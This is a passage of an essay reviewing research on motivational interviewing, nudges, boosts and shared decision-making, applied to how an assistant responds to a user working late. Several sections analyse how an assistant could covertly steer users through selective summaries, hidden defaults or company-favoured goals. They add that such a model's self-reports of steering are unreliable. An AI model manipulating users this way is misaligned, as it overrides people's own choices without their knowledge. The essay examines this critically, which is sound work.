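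*Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) tested whether a clinician's technique affects a client's change talk. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. The clinicians alternated between evoking change talk and functional analysis, which examines what leads up to drinking and what follows from it. They reinforced change talk only while evoking it.

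During the evoking stretches, change talk made up a much larger share of what the students said for and against change, by 1.19 standard deviations. The study compared each student only with themselves, so differences in motivation between students cannot explain the result. This is strong evidence that counsellors can produce change talk, though perhaps not very surprising, since someone asked "Why might you want to drink less?" will usually reply with reasons to drink less, whether or not those reasons motivate them. Because every student had both kinds of conversation, the design cannot establish whether evoking change talk affected later drinking.

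### What happened across 36 studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) examined both links together. It combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, in which coders had counted what counsellors and clients said in sessions. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or other drugs, and a few concerned behaviour such as gambling or diet. The researchers obtained raw data for 34 of the 36 samples, which reduces the risk of bias from studies reporting only favourable correlations.

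Coders call open questions, reflections and affirmations "MI-consistent", and they call confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice "MI-inconsistent". In the table, a negative correlation in the last four rows means less of the risky behaviour at follow-up.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MI-consistent skills and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent skills and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
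| MI-inconsistent behaviour and amount of change talk | Not significant |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of the counsellor's behaviour and change talk's share of the client's talk | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behaviour | Not significant |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk's share and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |
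| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behaviour | Not significant |

Skilful counsellors heard more change talk, as MI's theory predicts, but they also heard more sustain talk, where the theory predicts less. Part of the reason is that sessions ranged from 15 minutes to two hours, and clients have time to say more of both in a longer session. Suppose one client makes 12 statements for change and 6 against in 20 minutes, while another makes 30 of each in an hour. The second client made far more statements for change, but they were only half of that client's total, compared with two-thirds for the first. This is also why the share of change talk can predict behaviour when the amount does not.

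Magill and colleagues do not think session length explains everything. A client who feels safe with a counsellor will talk about what they like about drinking as well as what worries them, and MI is supposed to allow that. Studies that track the order of statements give clearer evidence, and they found that change talk was more likely than sustain talk to follow an MI-consistent remark. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, analysed 66 sessions with 14 patients with schizophrenia. Reflections and questions about taking medication led directly to change talk about 70% of the time, while affirming the patient or emphasising their control did so only about 6% of the time. Affirmation may still be useful, since a counsellor may affirm someone to build trust rather than to get a reply.

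Results are also mixed outside addiction treatment. Svensson, Forsberg and colleagues (2020), in *Dairy veterinarians' skills in motivational interviewing are linked to client verbal behavior*, recorded 36 Swedish vets advising on 170 cattle farms. Farmers produced 1.5 times as much change talk with the vets most skilled in MI as with untrained vets, but the results for sustain talk and for the proportion of change talk were inconclusive. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, studied 62 patients. Patients whose counsellors used more MI techniques produced more of both kinds of talk, but a smaller proportion of it was change talk, and nothing the researchers measured predicted whether patients took their pills on time more often. Hogan and colleagues suggest that taking pills on schedule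 depends on more than motivation.

In the 2018 meta-analysis, the ratio of reflections to questions also had no significant relationship with the proportion of change talk, and the proportion of reflections that were complex had only a very weak one (0.05). The MITI sets thresholds for both measures, so a language model that asks far more than it reflects departs from MI as experts practise it, but it isn't clear that the user is worse off.

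### Whether the talk causes the change

Even the correlations that support MI's theory could exist if the theory were false. In *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, a short talk for trainees, Miller raises the objection himself: "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't." A drinker who has more or less decided to cut down will say so in the session and then cut down, so their words can predict the change without causing it.

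In 2003, Amrhein and colleagues found that clients' statements of commitment late in a session predicted how well they were doing a year later. Magill and colleagues cite this finding as having started this line of research. Voicing a commitment may have strengthened it, as the theory holds, or clients who had made up their minds by the end of the session may have said so. The finding fits both explanations equally well. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, later found that some types of change talk and sustain talk are more useful than others for predicting outcomes, but better prediction would not settle which explanation is right.

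Clients can also influence how counsellors behave. Counsellors find it easier to stay warm and curious with a client who wants to change, and even a trained counsellor is tempted to argue with a stubborn one. Either tendency would produce a correlation between the counsellor's style and the client's drinking, even if the style had no effect.

By a rough calculation, change talk could explain only about a fifth of MI's short-term effect on substance use. If a counsellor's consistency with MI affects behaviour only through the share of change talk, then in a simple chain the two correlations multiply to about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16). MI's short-term effect against no intervention is a standardised difference of 0.2, which is already small and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The comparison is loose, because the 0.11 describes differences among counsellors who were all practising MI, while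 the 0.2 compares MI with no intervention. But Magill and colleagues, who did not use this calculation, also conclude that more must be going on in these sessions than the theory describes.

Trials also make the effects of skill hard to see, because they use trained, closely monitored counsellors. Empathy averaged 4.3 out of 5 in the 2018 meta-analysis, and when nearly every counsellor scores high, empathy can't explain much of the variation in clients' outcomes. This may be why it predicted nothing there, although it had predicted drinking so well in Miller's early trial. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that deliberately used 18 counsellors ranging from beginners to experts. Young men whose sessions scored high on MI later had better drinking outcomes than men who got no intervention,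 while those whose sessions scored low did not. But even this study measured skill rather than assigning it, so a cooperative client could still have made a counsellor seem more skilled.

A direct test would randomly assign some clients to a counsellor who draws out their own reasons for changing and others to an equally warm counsellor who does not, then compare the clients' behaviour months later.

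### What this means for assistants

The evidence against confrontation is reasonably good. In the 1993 trial's randomised comparison, the confrontational style provoked more resistance and brought no compensating benefit. Gaume and colleagues review an analysis of 314 sessions from three studies, in which most MI skills had no reliable relationship with later drinking, but confrontation was associated with more drinking among American hospital patients. In a study of emergency patients, avoiding MI-inconsistent behaviour mattered more than how often counsellors used MI techniques. An assistant that stops accusing people of breaking their resolutions gives up no proven benefit.

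This evidence doesn't count against reminding people of what they said. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007), a history of harsh methods in American clinics, defines therapeutic confrontation as "direct, reality-oriented feedback" to clients about themselves. By that definition, even a polite mention at 11 p.m. of last month's resolution would be confrontation. In the MITI manual, the term has a narrower meaning and covers behaviour such as arguing, blaming, shaming or moralising.

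The case against unasked advice is weaker than motivational interviewing textbooks imply. The 2018 meta-analysis counted such advice together with confrontation and warnings, and all three were rare. Their combined correlation with sustain talk (clients' arguments against changing) was only 0.16, and we can't tell how much of that came from advice. Gaume and colleagues list advice to cut down or stop drinking among the promising but understudied ingredients of brief counselling. Asking permission first is still a sensible precaution for an assistant, since it takes only a few words and lets the user decline. But the evidence gives an assistant no reason to withhold a relevant fact or dodge a direct request for its opinion.

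Some of the benefit that MI's supporters credit to evoking reasons may come from information. Gaume and colleagues describe a trial with 279 heavy-drinking students, some of whom received personalised feedback on their drinking. Six months later, MI with feedback had reduced drinking more than either MI or feedback alone, and neither of those had reduced it more than a simple assessment. The combination also had an advantage in a trial with 727 students, but not in two smaller trials.

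If an assistant asked the user working late why free evenings matter to them, the user would probably give some reasons, but there is no good evidence that they would then stop work any earlier. The shortest motivational interviewing in the smoking trials took five minutes, and most of the research concerns drinking, drugs and tobacco. A single question to someone with a report due in the morning is very different from anything these trials tested.

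## When drawing out reasons becomes steering

Whoever draws out a person's reasons chooses which ones to draw out, even if doing so changes the person's behaviour only a little. The main ethical objection to motivational interviewing (MI) is about this choice. The counsellor decides on a change, asks questions that the client is likely to answer with arguments for it, repeats those arguments and does not pursue the others. The client hears a case for change in their own words and may conclude that the idea was theirs.

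### The case that MI is manipulative

Much of the material for this objection comes from MI's own literature. *Effectiveness and feasibility of a motivational interviewing intake (MII) intervention for increasing...*, the protocol for a trial of MI at the start of addiction treatment, has counsellors reinforce clients' talk about change "strategically to increase its frequency and strength". Lundahl and Burke introduce MI as the counselling style least likely to make people think they are being pushed, but they expect counsellors to bias their questions and reflections towards change when a client's health is clearly at stake.

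Ordinary advice is easier to resist than motivational interviewing (MI). If a counsellor says "You should stop working at night", the late worker knows whose opinion it is and can reject it. If the worker voices that opinion themselves, they have nobody to argue with. MI also works less well when the worker feels pressured, so it depends on them not noticing any pressure. That brings it close to hidden influence, which many philosophers count as manipulation. The evidence that change talk causes change is weak, so the influence may often fail, but a counsellor can still be trying to steer the worker when it does.

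Summaries show the problem most clearly. Suppose the late worker has told a counsellor six things. They miss having dinner with their partner, they are tired, and in March they managed to stop at nine for two weeks. They also do their best work at night, their boss sends changes in the evening, and they hope for a promotion in spring. The counsellor could summarise this selectively:

> "You like the quiet at night, but you're tired and you miss those dinners with your partner. And in March you showed that you can stop at nine. What do you think you'll do?"

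Or the counsellor could give an even summary:

> "You miss dinner with your partner, you're tired, and for two weeks in March you stopped work at nine. You also do your best work at night, your boss sends changes in the evening, and you're hoping for a promotion. Which of these matters most to you?"

Everything in the selective summary is true, so the worker has no false statement to correct. But it leaves out the boss and the promotion, and it puts the one remaining reason for night work first, before a "but" that discounts it. This is good practice by MI's standards. Lundahl and Burke say that a summary may start with sustain talk but typically builds towards change talk and ends with it. The even summary includes all the worker's reasons, though it isn't perfectly neutral either, because something has to come last and here it is the promotion.

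### The reply, and whether it covers a company's assistant

Miller and Rollnick reply that MI cannot create motives a person lacks. They add that the counsellor and client should agree on the aim, and that counsellors should not use MI to move someone towards an outcome in which the counsellor or their institution has a stake.

Skilful reflection can't make someone miss a partner they don't miss. Lundahl and Burke describe the process as evoking motivation rather than installing it. But an ambivalent person has motives on both sides by definition. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training...*, a trial of MI training for helpline counsellors, explains that MI assumes people always have reasons to do something, even when they aren't motivated to do it. If so, limiting an assistant to motives the user already has rules out very little. A career coach could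 use the same techniques on the same worker, ask why they rate the promotion a seven and not a four, and draw out an equally sincere case for working late. An assistant that remembers months of conversation has even more material, and could find sincere quotations in favour of almost anything the user has considered.

Agreement on the aim is a stronger answer to the objection. If the worker has asked a counsellor, "Help me stop", a selective summary is part of the help they asked for. A user who wants a plan at 11 p.m. has agreed only to get a plan. Neither their remark last month about stopping night work nor their acceptance of a company's terms of service was a request for anyone to persuade them to stop. An assistant can get agreement by asking, "Do you want me to help you stick to that?" This part of the reply covers the assistant only if the user says yes, and then about as well as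 it covers a counsellor.

The rule about stakes is the hardest for a company to satisfy, and human institutions have trouble with it too. *Ambivalence*, a review of why patients hesitate to join clinical trials, proposes using MI's four tasks with these patients and using change talk to reduce their resistance to taking part in treatment. Whoever runs a trial needs participants, so the patient is talking to someone with an interest in the answer.

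A company that sells an assistant has a stake in many of its users' decisions. Its stake in whether they work at night is weak and mixed, because late sessions mean more use, but a reputation for caring about users' sleep may also be good for business. Its stake is much stronger when a user is deciding whether to cancel a subscription, or whether to talk to a friend about a problem instead of the assistant. Applied strictly, the rule would bar commercial assistants from directional MI altogether, along with many private clinics. A more workable version would bar it only where the company gains from a particular decision. Users would then have to trust the company to identify those cases, since they can't see its accounts or its training data.

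The reply is therefore a much stronger defence of a counsellor whose client has asked for help with a change than of an assistant that infers a goal and starts collecting arguments for it.

### Staying neutral on purpose

Counsellors sometimes decide not to favour any outcome for a particular goal, even if they have a private opinion. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, calls this choice equipoise. He contrasts it with equanimity, the calm and balanced manner he wants from MI counsellors whether or not they favour a change.

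He thinks whether to have children is none of the counsellor's business. He leans towards encouraging a teenager to use condoms, and he has no doubt about steering a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, or a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time. For the cases in between, he borrows a test from Theresa Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works on her feet for ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would accept the counsellor having no view about this client. She would surely object if the client were a drunk driver, but she probably wouldn't care when an office worker finishes a report. This suggests that an assistant should by default stay neutral about users working late.

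Staying neutral takes effort, because people steer without noticing. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed transcripts of sessions with Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, and found that Rogers reinforced some kinds of statement more than others, although Rogers believed he responded to everything his clients said with the same acceptance. Miller recalls in *Evolution of motivational interviewing* that the Norwegian therapists' questions brought out rules he had been following without realising it. A language model that learned from human approval may well have such habits too, and its reports of them are unreliable.

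Miller's recommended tool for equipoise is the decisional balance, with its equal attention to pros and cons. The idea is old. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised a friend, the chemist Joseph Priestley, to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add reasons for and against over several days, and strike out those that balanced each other. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned it into a formal counselling procedure in 1977. Their version also separated gains and losses for the person from those for other people, but most counsellors now use a simple grid. The late worker's might look like this:

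| | Stop at nine | Keep working late |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Dinner with partner, more sleep | Quiet hours, the boss gets changes the same night |
| Disadvantages | Missed messages, perhaps no promotion | Tiredness, little time with partner |

A counsellor in equipoise asks about all four boxes, and takes the same care over what to affirm, reflect and include in the summary.

### Even-handed questions can also move people

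The trials suggest that a decisional balance, which gives equal attention to the reasons for and against a change, can itself tilt a person's decision. An assistant therefore can't treat it as a neutral technique to use whenever it is unsure what a user wants.

Gaume and colleagues review two trials with American students who drank heavily. In the first, with 131 students, neither a half-hour discussion of pros and cons nor a written version changed drinking, compared with an assessment alone. The second, with 509 students, compared ordinary motivational interviewing (MI), MI with a decisional balance (an exercise in weighing pros and cons), and an assessment alone. After a month, ordinary MI had improved every measure of drinking relative to the assessment, but MI with the exercise had not. The researchers who ran the trial suspected that the exercise had reminded students what they liked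 about drinking.

The effect of weighing pros and cons seems to depend heavily on whether someone has already made up their mind. In four experiments published in 2012, Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing one of their own goals. People who were still deciding became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their decision against the doubts the exercise raised. So the same balanced question might weaken one user's resolution about night work and strengthen another's, and an assistant that has seen only last month's remark doesn't know whether the user has already decided.

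Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017), in *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, tested the exercise on 82 college students who smoked and had no intention of quitting. Each student had one session of either decisional balance in the style of MI or health education about quitting. The decisional balance sessions scored more than a standard deviation higher for MI skill. Yet students rated the advantages of smoking more highly after those sessions, while students who got health education rated them lower. The difference between the groups was half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.0.

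This is weaker evidence against the decisional balance than it first appears. Over the following four weeks, both groups smoked less and tried to quit more often, with no significant difference between them. Changes in the perceived advantages of smoking did not predict who quit. Krigel and colleagues compared the exercise with health education, not ordinary MI, so the trial can't show that MI would have done better. It does show that a skilful, even-handed conversation can shift what people think of their options.

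*Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of trials, raises the same worry about a medical test. Two of the studies it covers put particular emphasis on exploring ambivalence, which the review suggests may have deepened some people's reluctance to have the test.

MI's developers conclude that counsellors should not use a decisional balance to promote a change. That is sensible advice for an addiction clinic, but it doesn't show that the exercise distorts people's judgement. Someone who grows less committed to a goal after listing its costs may have noticed costs they had overlooked. Whether that is a harm depends on whether they should have pursued the goal, which a counsellor in equipoise has declined to decide.

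Developers have no neutral way to handle users who are undecided about a change. Selective questions aim to move these users towards the change, even-handed questions may move them away from it, and saying nothing leaves them with whatever is on their mind at the time. A developer who knows these tendencies and chooses even-handed questions in order to keep users as they are is also steering. Even-handed questions still have an advantage, because the result depends on the users' own reasons and how much they care about them, and much less on what the developer hoped for.

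### Nudges and boosts

A nudge, such as putting the shorter plan first, involves no conversation about reasons. How much a nudge matters depends partly on how well nudges work, and researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how well they do.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several ways of correcting for that bias. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Where a study reported several results, the last column uses only the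 most precise one.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (how the options are described) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (how the options are arranged) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (help in acting on an intention) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis makes a stronger claim than its results support. For nudges as a whole, the data were about equally likely with and without an average effect, and the most precise results favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an effect is much stronger for information nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They stress how widely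 the effects vary and make an exception for defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Published studies of defaults average 0.68, though some found no effect and two found one in the wrong direction.

These corrections rest on assumptions about unpublished studies. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a Replication Index blog analysis, points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around that average. If most nudges have little effect and a few have a large one, the published results would look much the same without many unpublished failures.

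Most of this argument doesn't apply to government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges in public services. The nudges in these trials raised take-up of whatever they promoted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. A 1.4-point effect is small for any one person, but it would add up across an assistant's users.

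A plan that stops at midnight unless the user objects is a default, the kind of nudge most likely to work. It would also reach people when they are easiest to influence. In *Nudgeability*, de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) reviewed when nudges succeed and concluded that they have little effect on people with clear preferences and the most effect on people who are ambivalent or unsure. In one study, people who first put their preferences into words were less affected by the nudge. To avoid nudging the late worker, an assistant can therefore ask which plan they want before showing them one.

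Boosts are interventions that build a person's own competence to make and carry out decisions. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) includes examples such as teaching people to read medical test results as counts of patients instead of percentages, and "self-nudging", where people change their own surroundings, for instance by adjusting which notifications they receive. By definition, the aim of a boost must be transparent to the person, who can decline it. An assistant could offer to show the late worker how to estimate the hours left in a report, so that next time they know by mid-afternoon whether they will have to work into the night. The skill is equally useful whether or not someone wants to work late, and they keep it after the chat ends.

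Boosts take time and attention, which the user does not have at 11 p.m. Choosing which skill to teach can also favour an outcome, since a lesson in muting work email mostly helps the user stop working. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge the danger of making individuals responsible for problems they didn't cause. If the boss sends changes at ten every night, better self-management is at most a partial solution. It is unclear whether boosts change behaviour more than nudges do. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts and found an average effect of 0.17, which fell to 0.06 after correction for publication bias. That average covers all three kinds of intervention, so it doesn't compare boosts with nudges.

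### Telling support from steering

Looking at how the conversation went is a more useful way to judge whether the influence was fair than asking people afterwards whether they are glad of it. Their answer won't settle the matter, because the influence may have produced the gladness. Asking four questions reveals most of what is wrong with the selective summary and the hidden default.

**Who chose the direction?** If the user said "Help me stop working at night" and still means it, questions that favour stopping serve the user's own goal. If the assistant inferred that goal from an old remark, or the company prefers it, the same questions are steering. This matters more than the other three because a conversation can be open, fair and easy to leave and still push someone toward a goal they didn't choose.

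**One test is whether the method would still work if the assistant disclosed it.** For example, the assistant might begin, "I'm going to ask about your reasons for stopping and skip your reasons for working, because you told me you want to stop." A user would probably object unless they had asked for that help, and the watered-down plan could not work at all if disclosed. But passing this test is not enough. De Ridder and colleagues found that nudges generally work just as well when people know about them, and in one study twice as many people stayed with a default after learning that it was there. They also cite a field study in which default electricity contracts led poorer households to pay more than they would have wanted to. Most of the research on disclosure used defaults, often in hypothetical choices, so it is weak evidence about whether a slanted summary would keep its effect.

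**Do contrary reasons get a fair hearing?** A user who reads a summary of the conversation the next morning should find their reasons for working late stated in terms they would accept. Those reasons don't need equal time, since someone who has asked for help with stopping may not want to spend half the conversation on the case for night work. But the assistant should still mention the promotion if the user thinks it matters.

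Motivational interviewing (MI) can make it hard to take "no" for an answer. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) describes resistance to change as an expression of ambivalence. That is kinder than calling it stubbornness, but a counsellor who interprets every refusal this way will treat each "no" as a reason to keep exploring and never accept it. When a user working late says "No, I'm finishing this tonight", the assistant should take them at their word and write the best all-night plan it can.

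## How shared decision-making combines information with personal values

In spring, the late worker's boss offers them the promotion they have been hoping for. It pays £6,000 a year more and means leading a team overseas, with calls two evenings a week. The worker asks an assistant, "Should I take it?" The answer depends on these facts and on how much the worker cares about money, leading a team and free evenings. Doctors use shared decision-making (SDM) for similar medical choices, where several options are reasonable and the best one differs from person to person.

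### Which decisions it suits

Elwyn, Dehlendorf and colleagues (2014), in *Shared Decision Making and Motivational Interviewing*, sort medical situations by whether the evidence clearly favours one course of action. A woman with early breast cancer can have the whole breast removed (a mastectomy) or only the tumour (a lumpectomy), and the long-term outcomes don't clearly favour either. They call this equipoise, using the word to describe the options, whereas Miller uses it for a counsellor's decision not to favour an outcome. For an overweight smoker with diabetes, the evidence clearly favours quitting, but the smoker may not want to. Elwyn and colleagues suggest shared decision-making (SDM) for the woman and motivational interviewing (MI) for the smoker.

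Many problems need both motivational interviewing (MI) and shared decision-making (SDM). One invented patient, Bill, is a 55-year-old security guard with diabetes who skips his pills and has no real interest in exercise. The evidence clearly favours lowering his blood sugar, so his doctor uses MI to ask what matters to him, and learns that his knees hurt and that frequent trips to the toilet interrupt his work. Bill could lower his blood sugar by losing weight, taking his present pills more reliably, adding new ones or starting insulin, which tends to cause weight gain. Because he has several options, the doctor switches to SDM and goes through the pros and cons with him. Bill, who already has side effects and is wary of insulin, decides to take his pills regularly, work on his diet with his wife and exercise at home.

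A doctor who wrongly thinks the evidence has settled a question will draw out a patient's arguments for one option when the patient needs to compare several. An assistant could make this mistake with the user who is working late by treating night work like smoking. Finishing a report and getting sleep are both reasonable goals, so the choice at 11 p.m. is more like a choice about surgery than a decision to quit smoking. Shared decision-making is therefore the safer starting point when an assistant doesn't know what the user has decided. Motivational interviewing fits better once the user has firmly decided to stop working late but keeps doing it. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick) similarly distinguishes tools that support a decision from tools that support a change in behaviour, because the two have different aims.

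### Four relationships between doctor and patient

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ways for a doctor to deal with a patient. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the patient's values. The table applies them to the worker's question about the promotion.

| Model | Assumption about the person's values | What an assistant might say |
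|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Everyone shares the same objective values | "Turn it down. Your health and your relationship come first. I've drafted a polite refusal." |
| Informative | The person has fixed values and knows them | "It pays £6,000 more and takes up two evenings a week. Tell me what you decide and I'll write the reply." |
| Interpretive | The person's values are unclear or in conflict | "It sounds as if you want to lead a team but dread losing more dinners with your partner. Have I understood you?" |
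| Deliberative | The person can revise their values through discussion | "I think you should decline. You've been putting work ahead of your partner, and I'd question whether it deserves that. What do you think?" |

All four models leave some room for autonomy, but the term means something different in each. In the paternalistic model, it requires only the patient's agreement, which may come afterwards. In the informative model, it is the patient's control over the decision. In the interpretive model, it includes understanding oneself, and in the deliberative model, it includes working out which values are worth having.

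Emanuel and Emanuel reject the informative model as an ideal because people are often unsure what they want and, as Frankfurt argued, can reflect on their desires and change them. They also warn that under the interpretive model, a doctor with little time may unwittingly present their own values as the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may go along with it. They prefer the deliberative model, in which a good doctor recommends a course of action and tries to persuade the patient that it is worthwhile, without imposing it.

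Two objections are that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else in life, and that a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor they saw. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, and that doctors should discuss only values that bear on health. These replies don't work well for an AI assistant, because millions of people use the same few models and a question about a promotion can touch on almost any part of someone's life.

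The interpretive model therefore seems a better default for assistants, as long as the assistant offers its interpretation as a guess. Emanuel and Emanuel allow exceptions to the deliberative model. They accept the paternalistic model in emergencies and the informative one for a single visit to a walk-in clinic, and they recommend the interpretive one for people whose values are clear but conflict. Their example is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. When it returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, she is torn about whether to have the treatment after all.

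Emanuel and Emanuel also argue that many early advocates of shared decision-making (SDM) were describing the informative model under another name, because they wanted doctors to supply facts and patients to supply values. Whether this criticism still holds depends on how much help patients get in forming a view, and later versions of SDM give this more attention.

### Three kinds of talk in one treatment decision

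*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides the conversation into team talk, option talk and decision talk. Elwyn and colleagues revised a 2012 version after consulting researchers and clinicians, though only 7 of the 153 people who completed their main survey described themselves as patients.

The example below uses a patient from Emanuel and Emanuel's paper, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread to her lymph nodes. She is recently divorced and has just gone back to work. The conversation is invented, and the figures date from 1992, so they can't be used to predict outcomes today.

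In team talk, the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers support so that the patient doesn't feel left to decide alone, and asks about her goals. The doctor says, "There's more than one good way to treat this, and the best one depends on what matters to you. We'll work it out together. What are you most hoping for?" The patient answers that she wants to live, and that she wants the whole breast removed because she believes that must be safest.

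In option talk, the doctor compares the alternatives. Percentages and phrases such as "halves the risk" can confuse people, since halving a risk may mean going from 40 people in 100 to 20, or from 2 to 1. The doctor therefore uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people:

- Of 100 women who have a mastectomy, about 80 are alive ten years later and about 20 have died.
- Of 100 women who have a lumpectomy followed by radiotherapy, the numbers are the same.
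- Of 100 women who have a lumpectomy without radiotherapy, the cancer comes back in the breast in 30 to 40, and does not in the other 60 to 70.

The patient now knows that mastectomy would not improve her chance of survival. In decision talk, the doctor asks what matters most to her. She says she would like to keep her breast but worries about fitting radiotherapy around a new job. The doctor might reply, "You'd prefer to keep your breast if you can manage the hospital visits. Shall we look at what the visits would involve before you decide?" The patient has moved from a preference based on a mistaken belief to an informed one. Another woman with the same facts might choose a mastectomy to avoid radiotherapy, and she would be deciding just as well.

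The conversation can return to an earlier kind of talk, or continue over several visits. In practice, information tends to take up most of the conversation. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings in which specialists discussed cancer treatment with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of the statements that fitted the model, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. An assistant creates the same imbalance when it answers the question about the promotion with a long list of pros and cons.

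### How doctors misjudge what patients want

Doctors may skip the conversation about values because they think they already know what the patient wants. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, call it a preference misdiagnosis when the doctor is wrong. They imagine two women who have unnecessary breast surgery. Linda never had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry after finding that it mixed up her biopsy results. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. After her mastectomy, she talks to a friend who took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realises she would have refused surgery if she had thought it through. She says nothing, so her doctor never learns of the mistake.

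Surveys suggest that doctors often misjudge patients' priorities. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but the actual figure was 59%. These group comparisons show that a doctor's general impression of what patients want can be badly wrong, but not how often a doctor misreads an individual patient.

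Mulley and colleagues also point out that patients often change their minds once they know more. In a Toronto trial, 75% of patients with stable angina (chest pain from heart disease) preferred surgery under usual care, compared with 58% of those who used a decision aid. This is a slightly different problem, since a patient can still want the same things but learn that surgery is a poor way to get them.

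They advise doctors to stop asking themselves "What would I do?" and instead start from data about what similar patients want, then test that guess in conversation. They also suggest recording a patient's general priorities, such as a dislike of experimental treatments, though a serious illness may change them. An assistant's mistakes can go unnoticed, as Susan's doctor's did, because a user who gets a plan built around the wrong priority may just follow it.

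### Decision aids and values clarification

A decision aid is a tool, such as a booklet, website or video, that sets out a choice, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them, which is called values clarification. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) distinguish implicit methods, which only describe the options vividly or encourage reflection, from explicit methods, which require the person to do something, such as rank considerations, divide a fixed number of points among them or talk them over with someone. In an exercise called social matching, people see how several characters made the decision and pick the one they identify with.

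Multicriteria decision analysis also calculates which option best fits a person's answers. The late worker, for example, could give each consideration a weight, with weights totaling 1, and score each option from 0 to 10 on each consideration.

| Consideration | Weight | Accept the promotion | Decline it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with partner | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Leading a team | 0.3 | 9 | 2 |
| Pay | 0.2 | 8 | 4 |
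| **Weighted total** | | **5.8** | **5.4** |

Accepting scores (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 8) = 5.8. If the worker moves just 0.1 of the weight from leading a team to evenings, accepting falls to 5.2 and declining rises to 6.0. The totals are too sensitive to the weights for the worker to base the decision on them, but they show that the choice depends on how the worker weighs evenings against leading a team.

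Whoever draws up such a table can steer the result. This one omits sleep, and a worker who received it ready-made might not notice. Witteman and colleagues caution that a fixed list of considerations may leave people no room to add their own. The table can also omit options. If the boss agreed to move the calls to mornings, the worker might score the job 7 for evenings, which would raise its total to 7.8, well ahead of both alternatives.

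### How researchers judge a decision

Researchers usually can't tell whether a patient made the right choice, so they measure decisional conflict, regret and value match instead. Decisional conflict is how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their values patients feel, and they answer a questionnaire about it before deciding. A later questionnaire measures regret by asking whether they would make the same choice again. To measure value match, researchers compare what patients said mattered to them with what they chose.

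All of these measures can mislead. A confident verdict from an assistant could reduce decisional conflict without improving the decision. People may regret a sensible choice that turned out badly. Assessing value match requires measuring values accurately, and researchers disagree about how to do that, or whether it is possible.

Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) reviews 209 trials, which covered 71 decisions and included 107,698 participants. The table compares decision aids with usual care, which could include general information.

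| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate understanding of risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
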